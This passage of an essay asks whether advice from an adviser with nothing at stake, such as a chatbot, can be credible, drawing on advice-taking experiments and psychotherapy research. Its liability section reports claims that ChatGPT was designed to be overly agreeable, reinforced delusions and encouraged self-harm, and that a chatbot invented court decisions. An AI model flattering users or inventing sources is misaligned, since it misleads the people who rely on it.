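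*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes that an AI system assert or deny something only when it can produce a certificate that an auditor can check and the public can contest, and otherwise return "Undetermined". This would suit a question about tax rates, but whether the woman's bakery will last a year is a matter of judgment. A chatbot that told her the rent looked high, and why, would be more useful to her than one that kept silent until it could certify an answer.

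A chatbot can't give her anyone to hold to account. If her friend's advice is careless, the friend owes her an explanation and perhaps an apology. A chatbot will produce both on request, but it has nothing at stake in either. Roy's charge is strongest here, and even perfect accuracy wouldn't answer it. Whether anyone owes the woman money is a question for the courts.

### Who can be made to pay

The clearest cases involve a business that puts a chatbot on its own website. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had wrongly said that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after the flight. The airline had in effect suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this.

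People who pass on a chatbot's words as their own may also have to pay if those words are false. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions ChatGPT had invented. *Acting with AI* (2026) asks when the developer should share the blame in such a case. If the interface presented invented decisions as though it had looked them up, with no sign of doubt and no advice to check them, the developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation.

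Ordinary users who act on bad advice are in a weaker position. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher and Elliott (2026) tested 23 chatbot models released since 2023 and found that newer models increasingly do work that courts reserve for lawyers, and less often recommend seeing a lawyer when the stakes are high. A client can sue a careless lawyer, who can also lose the right to practise. Escher and Elliott conclude that people who rely on a chatbot for legal advice have too little protection and too few ways to seek redress.

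The largest threat to a developer now comes from American states. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The suit makes ten claims under consumer-protection law and seeks to hold Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, personally liable (Tech Times, 2026, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front*). In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later Florida asked for an order to halt the development of ChatGPT (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

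On 14 October eight more states filed separate suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust and use it more, according to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also allege that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. Scripps News reports in *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that British Columbia sued in September and that the company faces dozens of private suits.

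OpenAI replies that it has built protections for young users that many competitors lack. In three private suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it has argued that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If courts accepted the second argument, the comparison with a cracked bottle would fail in law, though it might still hold in ethics.

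By early December there was no news of a ruling on Florida's request, and the eight newer suits were still in their early stages. The sums could be large. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) mentions that in August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over harm to teenagers, which resolved claims by nearly every state.

None of this would get the woman her savings back. The states are suing over how ChatGPT treats people in general, and the harms they describe are medical, psychological and violent. But if they win, developers will have a reason to make chatbots less agreeable, which might make a chatbot's approval more credible.

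Legal liability could make chatbots' objections less credible. A family can sue over a chatbot that encouraged something disastrous, but hardly anyone will sue because a chatbot talked them out of opening a bakery that would have thrived. A developer that pays only for the first kind of mistake has a reason to train its model to object too often, and the woman would learn as little from that model's objection as from the café owner's. But in legal advice, at least, Escher and Elliott's audit suggests that developers have so far been making chatbots that answer more and send fewer people to a lawyer.

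## Experiments on whose advice people take

Lawsuits may change what chatbots tell people, but they don't show how far people follow advice. Psychologists have been measuring that since the 1990s, mostly with questions more mundane than whether to open a bakery.

In the standard experiment, a participant sees a question, such as the year in which the Suez Canal opened, and types an estimate. Later the computer shows the question again, together with the participant's own answer and somebody else's, and the participant gives a final answer. The *weight of advice* is how far the participant has moved towards the other person's answer, as a fraction of the distance between the two:

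weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If the first estimate is 100, the advice is 160 and the final estimate is 118, the participant has moved 18 of the 60 units toward the advice, so the weight is 0.3. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

How far they should have moved depends on how accurate the adviser is. Suppose the two people's errors are independent, neither leans high or low, and the adviser's typical error is r times the participant's. The final estimate is then most accurate on average when

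weight = 1 / (1 + r²).

The best weight to give advice is 0.5 if the adviser is as accurate as the person being advised, 0.8 if the adviser's errors are half as large, and still 0.2 if they are twice as large. In these experiments, the best weight measures how credible the advice is, and the weight people actually give it measures how far they accept it. The adviser's stake can matter here only by changing the size of the adviser's errors relative to the person's own.

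### How much people discount advice

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 people and found that people gave advice an average weight of 0.39, meaning they moved 39% of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's. That would be the right weight if the adviser's errors were about 25% larger than their own. But the advisers in these experiments are often people much like the participants, and no worse at the task.

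*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) reports three experiments carried out in Israel. In the first, 30 students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, then saw advice and gave final answers. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. The advice came from students who had answered the same questions earlier and were identified on the screen only by a letter. The advisers' estimates were off by about 50 years on average, and the participants' own by 56. Yet participants gave the advice an average weight of only 0.27, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it fully, and 28 of the 30 gave it less weight than their own estimates. Using the correct dates, Yaniv calculated that the weights producing the most accurate answers would have averaged 0.44.

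The advisers were students who had typed dates into a computer some time before and whom nobody could identify, so they had about as little at stake as an adviser can have. Their advice still reduced the participants' average error from 56 years to 45, though participants trusted it less than they should have.

Participants lost little accuracy by discounting advice. If they had all raised every weight by 0.17, the gap between the actual and the best average weight, their errors would have fallen by only another 3 to 6%. The difference is small because even a modest weight brings most of the benefit. When two people are equally accurate, the average squared error of the final estimate is proportional to (1 − w)² + w², where w is the weight given to the advice. This is 1 without advice, 0.58 at a weight of 0.3 and 0.5 at the best weight, so a weight of 0.3 already gives 84% of the benefit.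 *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* likewise reports that participants missed only 13% of the possible gain in accuracy on average.

A small shift can matter much more when the estimate feeds into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the woman expects her bakery to take $8,000 a week, her friend says $5,000, and the bakery needs $6,700 to survive. If she gives her friend's figure a weight of 0.39, she will expect $6,830 and sign the lease, even though she has taken the warning into account. With a weight of 0.5, she would expect $6,500 and walk away.

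Individual weights also vary a good deal around the average. In Yaniv's first experiment, 58% of the weights were 0.3 or less and 22% were 0.7 or more. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats a warning from the psychologists Jack Soll and Richard Larrick that an average weight can make people appear to compromise when they are using a mixture of strategies. If seven people in ten ignored their advisers and the other three obeyed them, the average would be 0.3 even though nobody compromised. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a newer meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, examines these strategies.

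The true average may be somewhat lower than 0.39. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the published record. Researchers also usually count a participant who moves away from the advice as having ignored it, which pushes the average up. A woman who hears that her rent is too high and becomes more determined to open would score 0 rather than a negative number.

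### Why people discount it

Yaniv's explanation is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Someone who vaguely remembers a school lesson on the Suez Canal has a reason for her own date but sees none for the adviser's. This would explain why the more knowledgeable half of his participants gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the other half 0.33. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* mentions another possible cause, that people anchor on their first number and adjust it too little.

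Overconfidence and lack of information don't seem to fully explain why people discount advice. Participants in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* received feedback after every answer, and in the second experiment they also learned how they compared with their adviser. They still discounted the advice, and overrating their own ability did not account for it.

The habit of discounting advice may make sense outside the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, argues that participants in these experiments also live in a world where trusting too easily can turn out very badly. On this view, people discount a date suggested by a harmless stranger because other strangers have had reasons to mislead them. Discounting would then be a general response to advisers' interests, which people apply even to an adviser who has none.

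Yaniv points out that his participants had little reason to defend their first answers, because they worked in private, did not have to justify themselves, and had no stake in an answer such as 1905 for the date of the canal. People who have already made plans may be harder to persuade. He cites a review of genetic counselling which found that couples' intentions beforehand were the best predictor of what they later decided about having children.

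### Advice far from one's own view

Yaniv's other two experiments varied how far the advice was from the participant's own estimate. In the second, 48 participants saw other people's real estimates, which the computer chose to be near their own, at a middle distance or far away (24, 50 and 94 years on average). In the third, with 76 participants, the computer made up the advice by adding or subtracting about 18, 43 or 72 years from each participant's own answer. Yaniv again divided the participants into halves by how accurate they had been before they saw any advice.

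| Average weight of advice | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real advice, better-informed half | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Real advice, less-informed half | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Made-up advice, better-informed half | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Made-up advice, less-informed half | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Better-informed people gave less weight to advice that was further from their own view. Less-informed people did so only in the third experiment. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* later found that the effect of distance is more complex than researchers had assumed, so the pattern in the table may not always hold.

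Advice further from the hearer's own estimate can change it more, even when the hearer gives that advice less weight. A weight of 0.17 on advice 94 years away shifts the estimate by about 16 years, while a weight of 0.33 on advice 24 years away shifts it by about 8. An adviser who cared only about moving the hearer's estimate would therefore still gain by exaggerating, at least over these distances.

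It can be reasonable to give less weight to advice that is far from one's own estimate. When two people's estimates are 90 years apart, at least one is badly wrong, and a person who knows the subject well can often assume it is the other person's. In the second experiment, real advice reduced errors by only 6% for the better-informed half, compared with 27% for the less-informed half. But Yaniv sorted people by their actual accuracy, which they did not know. The woman may feel well informed about bakeries because, after months of planning, she knows her own well.

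A critic may also be the only person who disagrees. Harries, Yaniv and Harvey, in *Combining advice*, found that people who received a few opinions at once tended to discount an extreme one. If three friends have praised a woman's bakery and a fourth says it will fail, she is likely to set aside the fourth opinion.

The most worrying result concerns the made-up advice. Half of it pointed towards the correct date and half pointed away, so it contained no information, and participants' errors hardly changed. But they gave it an average weight of about 0.3, roughly what participants in the first experiment gave to real people's estimates, so they were not judging very well which advice to believe. They did distinguish good advice from bad to some extent. The better-informed half gave far advice a weight of 0.27 when it pointed towards the truth and 0.18 when it pointed away, presumably because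 they could recall more that supported the former.

### An adviser's record

People respond to what they hear about an adviser's quality. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, advice had an average weight of 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. After a correction for missing studies, the figures are 0.29, 0.36 and 0.41. The difference between high and low is therefore 0.16 before the correction and 0.12 after it. Bailey and colleagues treat the low and neutral figures as practically the same, although their regression found a significant difference.

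People seem to compromise mildly with every adviser and to adjust too little for expertise. A weight of 0.48 on advice is right when the adviser is about as accurate as the person being advised, but an expert is presumably more accurate than that. A weight of 0.32 is too high for a novice whose errors are twice as large as that person's own.

Bailey and colleagues conclude that only the perceived quality of advice, and not its actual accuracy, independently predicted how much people used it. Their evidence on accuracy is thin, because they could code it for only 35% of the results and left it out of the analysis that separated the predictors from one another. People seem to judge advice better when they can see how it turns out. Participants in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, who got feedback after each answer, gave more weight to more accurate advisers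 and also considered how well an adviser's confidence matched their accuracy.

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured how much weight people gave to advisers in three experiments and how much they would pay for advice in a fourth. People formed opinions of advisers quickly, and a good reputation was easier to lose than to gain. This is especially hard on critics, who seldom get credit for a warning that people heed.

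*Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (Birnbaum and Stegner, 1979) reports five experiments in which participants judged the value of used cars using estimates from other people. These sources knew more or less about cars and were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral. A source's bias affected participants' judgments more when the source was an expert. In Birnbaum and Stegner's model, this happens because people first correct the estimate for bias and then weight the corrected figure by the source's expertise. For example, if a buyer takes $500 off an estimate from the seller's friend, the correction lowers the buyer's own judgment by $100 when the friend knows little about cars and gets a weight of 0.2, but by $300 when the friend is a mechanic and gets a weight of 0.6.

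That seems a sensible way to treat advice from the café owner across the road, who knows the street but doesn't want a competitor. It works only if people correct by the right amount, and the coin-jar experiment described earlier showed how easily they correct too little.

### Who pays for the advice, and who pays for mistakes

*Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?* (2008) describes three experiments on whether the price of advice affects how people use it, independently of its quality. The hearer pays this price. A consultant loses nothing by charging a client for an afternoon, so if she listens to him more closely because she paid, that doesn't make his advice more credible.

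A bonus for accuracy usually goes to the hearer too. Bailey and colleagues found that such bonuses had no effect on how much weight people gave advice once they accounted for other differences between the studies. A penalty for error would fall on the adviser instead. The coin-jar experiment showed that an adviser's pay can change what the advice is worth, but not how much more people trust an adviser who stands to lose by being wrong.

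### Advisers who follow their own advice

An adviser can put something at stake by following his own advice. Someone who says a wild mushroom is safe might be lying or guessing, but he is unlikely to eat it unless he believes it is safe. The example comes from a theory of *credibility-enhancing displays*, which are actions that would go against a person's interests if he didn't hold the belief they express. Eating the mushroom meets the condition for honest signals described earlier, since it does a truthful adviser no harm but could kill a liar. The mushroom would poison the liar even if the hearer never discovered the lie. But a sincere adviser who has misidentified the mushroom would eat it too.

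Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues tested the idea outside the laboratory in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (2018). They studied a campaign in 58 Connecticut towns, with 1.4 million residents in total, that promoted solar panels through one volunteer ambassador per town. Many of the ambassadors were local officials. About a third of the ambassadors installed panels through the programme themselves, and this group recruited 62.8% more households than the others.

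Keen ambassadors might both buy panels and work harder, so their keenness, rather than their panels, could explain the difference. To test this, the researchers compared towns by how shaded the ambassador's roof was. Heavy shade kept even keen ambassadors from installing panels, and it presumably had nothing to do with how good they were at recruiting. The effect remained in this comparison.

Researchers looked for the reason in three online experiments with 1,805 participants. In the first, 200 people read an ambassador's appeal and rated how likely they would be to install panels, from 1 to 7. The average was 5.06 if the ambassador had installed panels and 3.97 if not. In the second, 399 people also read that they had accidentally overheard the ambassador's real opinion of solar panels. That opinion affected their ratings much more than whether he had installed panels. The average was 4.89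 when he had no panels but privately believed in them, and 2.46 when he had panels but privately didn't. Averaged over both private opinions, ratings were only 0.4 of a point higher when he had installed panels, compared with 1.1 in the first experiment.

The third experiment, with 1,206 people, found a smaller effect for four less common habits, such as replacing a lawn or buying only second-hand goods. All three experiments measured what people said they would do, so the results from the Connecticut towns, where residents actually bought panels, matter more.

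So the ambassador persuaded people mainly because they believed he was sincere, and his own panels were a way of showing it. An adviser with nothing to lose could in principle be just as persuasive if people had another way to know what he thought. But people can rarely overhear an adviser's private opinion, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for a chatbot.

The ambassadors with panels probably didn't deserve all their extra influence. If an ambassador had no panels because a tree shaded his house, that was no evidence against panels on his neighbours' houses, but his neighbours were less likely to buy them. However, an ambassador who has been through the process may be able to explain it better. The roof comparison makes the study convincing, but it can't separate the effect of a better explanation from the effect of showing sincerity.

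### Speaking against one's interest

People also seem to trust a speaker who argues against his own interests. Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, lists nine earlier studies of this kind, from 1942 to 1976, including Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966). Speakers who took an unexpected position generally seemed more honest and impartial, and they changed more minds.

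Wood also describes an experiment she ran with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken, which explains the effect best. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. Thorough changes to the company's waste disposal would put its finances at risk, while gradual changes would put the river at risk. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river. Some participants learned that he had previously worked with industry, others that he had worked with environmental groups. In some versions he spoke to the company's workers, and in others to environmentalists and people who made their living from tourism.

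The same speech persuaded more people when the speaker was the former ally of industry, and also when the audience was the workers. Participants thought that a lifelong environmentalist was sincere but saw the matter from one side, and that a candidate who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear might be insincere. A candidate who faced a hostile audience had something to lose, which removed the doubt about his sincerity. It could not show whether his view was one-sided, just as losing her job couldn't show that the engineer had read the safety tests correctly.

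In principle, this extra trust is deserved. In the earlier example, the café owner condemned every bad plan, so if he ever praised the woman's plan, she could be certain it was good.

It is less clear how reliable the effect is. Wood mentions studies that failed to find it, perhaps because the participants had not expected the speaker to argue the other side. In one study she reviews, a speaker who argued as expected seemed slightly less credible than one whose background was unknown, but was just as persuasive. So a speaker may gain more by arguing against his interest than he loses by arguing for it.

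The people who read about the river had no opinion on it beforehand. Wood suspected that the effect would disappear if the message was very far from what the listener already believed. A listener who finds a claim absurd won't think the facts forced the speaker to make it, and will look for some other bias. If that is right, speaking against one's interest helps least with listeners who strongly disagree, and they are the people who most need to hear the objection.

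### Critics who play a part

Organizations that want disagreement sometimes assign someone to be devil's advocate and argue against a plan, whatever that person thinks of it. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which from 1587 had an official argue against each proposed saint. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagree, and Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives a first-hand account of two experiments.

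In the first experiment, groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Each participant favoured a low sum and saw scripted messages in which two of the others agreed. The third always made the same arguments for a high sum. In some groups this person appeared to mean them, while in others participants knew that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate.

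Participants then wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts supporting what they already believed.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tried to make the assigned critic as similar as possible to a sincere one. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed objections from a script. In one version, everyone knew that the accomplice believed what she was arguing, and she differed from a sincere dissenter only because the experimenter had asked her to argue it. Afterwards, participants listed as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions, but none of the three kinds of devil's advocate, including the one who believed her own case, made a significant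 difference.

Nemeth suggests that playing the part of a dissenter shows no courage, and that there is little point in trying to change the mind of someone who is only acting. The first idea depends on risk, since a sincere dissenter might annoy the group, while an assigned one has an excuse. The second applies even when the dissenter has nothing to lose. A sincere dissenter might be persuaded, so the others have a reason to take up her arguments and look for flaws in them.

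Later research partly supports these results. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed were less inclined to seek only information that supported their favourite option, and real disagreement worked better than a devil's advocate. But members who really disagree may also have different reasons and knowledge, so their sincerity may not be what helped. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups were less likely to keep putting money into a losing choice when they had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. An assigned critic may therefore be useful when someone already has doubts and needs an occasion to voice them. Neither experiment repeats Nemeth's comparison of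 identical words.

All of this research measured how people thought, searched or decided, not how far they moved towards the critic's view. Nemeth holds that sincere dissent improves thinking even when the dissenter is wrong, so it doesn't have to be credible to be useful.

Telling a chatbot to play the critic makes its objections weaker evidence, and it could also backfire. If people react to a chatbot as Nemeth's participants did to a devil's advocate, the woman could come away more certain of her bakery plan than before. That is only a possibility, because these experiments used human critics. Reacting that way would also be partly a mistake. She can learn little from an assigned objection about whether the critic thinks the plan is bad, but a calculation showing that she can't pay the rent is as good as it would be from a sincere critic.

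### People and algorithms

If people wanted their advisers to have a stake, they would be expected to give less weight to advice from a machine, which has none. Early research was divided on whether they do. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) cites a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues that found an aversion to algorithms, a 2019 study by Logg and colleagues that found a preference for them, and several studies that found neither. According to the paper, evidence has since accumulated that people use advice from chatbots and other algorithms about as much as advice from people.

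A forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) fits this conclusion. Each of 69 participants made 32 forecasts, some with advice from one source and some with advice from two. With one source, participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.41 if it came from a personal AI and 0.44 if it came from a human expert. With two, they gave their own first forecast only about a third of the weight. The experiment is too small to rule out a modest preference for either the AI or the expert. A second method estimated the human expert's weight at 0.55, with an uncertainty range of 0.37 to 0.71.

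Courts are a harder test, because a judge has to answer for the decision and already has a view of the defendant. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithmic advice to courts, reports modest effects. In one laboratory study, participants who saw an algorithm's advice changed their prediction in only 7% of cases. That figure isn't comparable to a weight of 0.4, because it measures how often people changed their answer, not how far they moved. Several studies of real courts found that officials often overrode the algorithm. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found that the odds of imprisonment were 37% lower where courts used such tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

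The review also gives some evidence on whether the algorithm deserved more trust. In another laboratory experiment, participants who saw its advice predicted better than those who did not, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone, so judged by accuracy they should have followed it more. However, the advice affected high-risk black and white defendants differently. A 2024 study of sentencing found that a convicted person's race, age, marital status and job all predicted when judges would deviate from the advice, and that these deviations led to longer sentences for black defendants.

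In most of the comparisons between people and machines, the human adviser is usually a stranger on a screen, which matters more here than the size of the studies. Of the 129 data sets that Bailey and colleagues analysed, 111 came from experiments in which people dealt with their advisers through a computer, and most of the advisers were anonymous. Such an adviser has no reputation or relationship with the participant to lose and normally nothing to gain, so participants who treat a chatbot the same way aren't overlooking a stake that the human has. The experiments show that people will move about two fifths of the way towards the advice of a person or machine with almost nothing at stake, but they can't show how much further the woman would move for a friend who had known her for twenty years.

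## What psychotherapy shows about being challenged

Clients know their therapist much better than the participants in those experiments knew their advisers, though not as well as they would know a friend of twenty years. They may meet every week for months. The therapist has to say unwelcome things, for example that a man drinks far more than most people his age, or that a woman's fear lasts because she never leaves the house. The therapist usually loses little if the client ignores her. Her fee is the same, and a client who stays unwell may even keep coming for longer. Researchers can also check later on outcomes such as whether the client is drinking less or feeling better, which they couldn't do with the abandoned bakery.

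Most clients have asked for help, so they are probably easier to challenge than someone who is happy with her plan. But many come because a court or a spouse insisted.

### The alliance

The therapeutic alliance is the bond between therapist and client, together with their agreement on the goals of the therapy and the tasks meant to achieve them. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire in which clients rate statements such as "I believe my therapist is genuinely concerned for my welfare" and "We agree on what is important for me to work on".

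Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, pooled 295 studies of more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.28 between the alliance and the outcome of therapy. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59% of clients with an above-median alliance have an above-median outcome, compared with 41% of the rest. The difference is modest but consistent, with only 2% of the studies finding a correlation below zero. The correlation was nearly the same in 23 samples of clients who had therapy by internet, email, video or phone.

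A good alliance doesn't require the therapist to agree with everything. Flückiger and colleagues include part of a real session with a man who worried too much and was supposed to keep a diary of his thoughts. He told the therapist to decide what was best, as the expert, and then called the diary "damned silly stuff". The therapist said that it was hard work and asked what the man was afraid of finding, without dropping the diary or defending it. The man feared the consequences of looking honestly at his old, wilder self, and wasn't sure whether to discuss the diary with his wife. If the therapist had argued for the diary, he might never have learned this.

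### Which comes first

Clients who are getting better may like their therapists more, in which case the alliance would be a result of improvement and not a cause. Researchers can't settle this by randomly assigning clients to a good or bad alliance, because that would be unethical and probably impossible.

Researchers have tried two other ways. The first is to adjust for how ill patients were at the start and how much they had already improved when they rated the alliance. In the 66 studies that reported the correlation with and without such adjustments, it fell only from 0.25 to 0.22.

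The second is to follow the same patients from one session to the next. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, did this over the first seven sessions, using data on 5,350 people from 17 studies. Patients mostly rated the alliance at the end of a session and their symptoms at the start of the next one. When a patient rated the alliance higher than usual, their symptoms tended to be milder than usual at the next rating. Milder symptoms were also followed by a better alliance, so each seems to improve the other.

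This makes it unlikely that the alliance is only a by-product of getting better. But something else in a good session, such as a well-chosen exercise, could have improved both that day's alliance rating and the symptoms a week later. The pattern also doesn't appear everywhere. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, the recent studies that measured alliance and symptoms most frequently found that the alliance had no effect on symptoms, according to *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder*.

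That review also suggests how an alliance might help. The treatment includes exposure, in which patients face what they fear. Someone afraid of germs might touch a door handle and then not wash their hands. In three of the studies, patients with a better alliance improved more only because they did more of these exercises. If that is right, the alliance helped only by getting patients to do something unpleasant that their therapist had recommended. An adviser who disagrees has to achieve something similar.

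### When the alliance breaks down

Therapists call a breakdown in the alliance a *rupture*. The client may withdraw, by going quiet or changing the subject, or confront the therapist with a complaint. Therapists can do either too.

Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026), in *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, found that ruptures were associated with worse outcomes, with a correlation of −0.21. They found only four suitable studies, with 301 clients in all. In one study of 44 young people with borderline personality disorder, ruptures late in therapy were associated with less improvement in symptoms but more improvement in relationships with other people, so a rupture may not be bad in every way.

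Eubanks, Muran and Safran combined 11 studies in *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2019) and found that clients did better when they and their therapists repaired a rupture than when they didn't (r = 0.29). Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018) raises the possibility that clients gain more from a repaired rupture than from never having had one. However, clients who are doing well may also be easier to reconcile with. If repair itself helped, training therapists in it should help their clients, but in six studies of such training the benefit was small and not statistically significant (r = 0.11).

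*Therapist Self-Disclosure and Immediacy* (Hill, Knox and Pinto-Coelho, 2018) describes a small repair. After a 52-year-old client told a long story, his 27-year-old therapist gently challenged him to talk about his feelings, and he bristled. She asked whether it was all right to ask him such things, and he said it was, but that he would probably bristle again. She asked what she should do then, and he told her to let it go. When she probed a little more, he admitted that he didn't like being interrupted in the middle of a story. He had objected to her timing, not to her question, and she could not have learned this if she had taken his irritation as a refusal.

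### Confronting drinkers

For a time, many American addiction programmes verbally attacked clients to try to break down their defences. The style came from Synanon, a community of former addicts founded in California in 1958, whose members shouted at and ridiculed one another in group sessions called the Game. White and Miller (2007), in *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment*, explain that everybody in Synanon gave and received this treatment, and that members supported each other as intensely as they attacked each other. Professional counsellors later adopted the attacks without the mutual support, and their clients could not confront them in return. Many counsellors believed that addicts were in such deep denial that nothing gentler would reach them.

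Miller, Benefield and Tonigan compared this approach with a gentler one in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (1993). They offered 42 problem drinkers, 18 women and 24 men, a two-session check-up and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group had the check-up immediately with a confrontational counsellor, another had it immediately with a client-centred counsellor, and the third waited for it as a comparison group. Both counselling styles conveyed the same kind of evidence, because the check-up told clients how their results compared with other people's.

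Miller and Rose's *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* describes two styles that the same counsellors used with clients. In the confrontational style, they tried to persuade clients that they needed to change, and challenged resistance as it arose. In the client-centred style, they focused on understanding the client's point of view, restated what they heard in their own words, and drew out the client's own worries about drinking. Clients in the client-centred group argued for changing about twice as much as the confrontational group and resisted about half as much.

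Drinking fell by 57% overall within six weeks, and the reduction lasted for a year. It fell by 69% in the client-centred group and 41% in the confrontational group, but with so few people, that difference could easily have been due to chance. The researchers learned more from recordings of the sessions. The more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (a correlation of 0.65). Clients who resisted more were also drinking more after six months, a year and two years.

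A correlation that large from such a small study is probably an overestimate, especially since the researchers found it for only one of the counsellor behaviours they examined. Causation may also run partly the other way, since a client determined to go on drinking gives a counsellor more to confront. But White and Miller cite an experiment by Patterson and Forgatch in which therapists switched between the two styles within a session, and clients' resistance rose and fell with the style. So confrontation does cause resistance, though it is less certain that resistance causes drinking.

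The same counsellors used both styles, and they had no more to lose when a client-centred session failed than when a confrontational one did. Yet clients resisted half as much in the client-centred sessions, so an adviser's stake can't be the only thing that determines how people take unwelcome news. The confronted clients also drank a good deal less than before, which suggests that the evidence itself persuaded people even when the counsellor's manner provoked resistance.

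Credible evidence doesn't always help patients. In the 1950s a French psychiatrist began filming patients while they were drunk and showing them the film once they were sober. Patients could hardly dispute a film of themselves. But in the first randomised trial of the method, 56% of those who had to watch their film dropped out of treatment, compared with 10% of the control group, and everybody in the film group relapsed soon after leaving.

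White and Miller reviewed four decades of trials and found none that showed confrontational counselling to be effective. In a trial of 137 older veterans in Dallas, a programme with empathic staff had more than twice the abstinence rate of one that confronted patients with their failures. Miller developed the main alternative to confrontation, so he isn't a neutral reviewer, and several of the trials were small. Still, nearly all the trials found either no difference or worse results with confrontation.

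One trial concerned the people with the most at stake, the drinkers' families. In a method devised by Vernon Johnson, relatives prepare with a counsellor and then surprise the drinker with a meeting at which each describes the harm the drinking has done. Researchers randomly assigned 130 worried relatives and friends to this method, to counselling based on Al-Anon (a fellowship for the families of alcoholics), or to a behavioural programme. In the behavioural group, 64% of the drinkers entered treatment, about three times as many as in the other two groups. Of those prepared for the Johnson meeting, 70% decided not to hold it. Relatives' love for the drinker may make their objections easier to believe, but it also gives them a strong reason to keep quiet.

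### Letting the client make the argument

Miller developed *motivational interviewing* as an alternative. Its guiding principle is that the client should voice the arguments for change, because people who feel pushed defend what they are doing.

Suppose a counsellor tells a man that he drinks more than 95% of men his age do, and he replies that everyone he knows drinks like that. A confrontational counsellor would tell him he is in denial. This one says, "So the figure surprises you, because among your friends you're about average." He agrees and says he isn't even the worst of them, although his wife no longer lets him drive the children home from football. The counsellor asks what he makes of that. He supposes his wife counts his drinks now. "And you'd rather she didn't have to," says the counsellor. He says he would hate it if the children started counting too. The counsellor asks if he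 would like to hear what others in his position have tried.

The counsellor has repeated his objection so that he knows she understood it, without withdrawing the figure or agreeing that his drinking is normal. She has left him to find his own reason to care about the figure. She has also left the decision to him, which is realistic because she can't stop him from drinking.

The evidence for the method is good but not overwhelming. In three trials, people who had a single session of motivational interviewing before starting addiction treatment were twice as likely to be completely abstinent three to six months later. Other trials found no benefit, and in some large ones the method worked at certain clinics but not at others. Recovery Research Institute's *Testing the active ingredients of motivational interviewing to reduce alcohol use* concludes that the method is better than no treatment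 but no better than other treatments. It is also unclear whether the client's own arguments cause the change. In the 1993 study, clients who argued more for changing did not go on to drink less. A later analysis of drug users found that clients who committed themselves more strongly, particularly towards the end of a session, were more likely to abstain.

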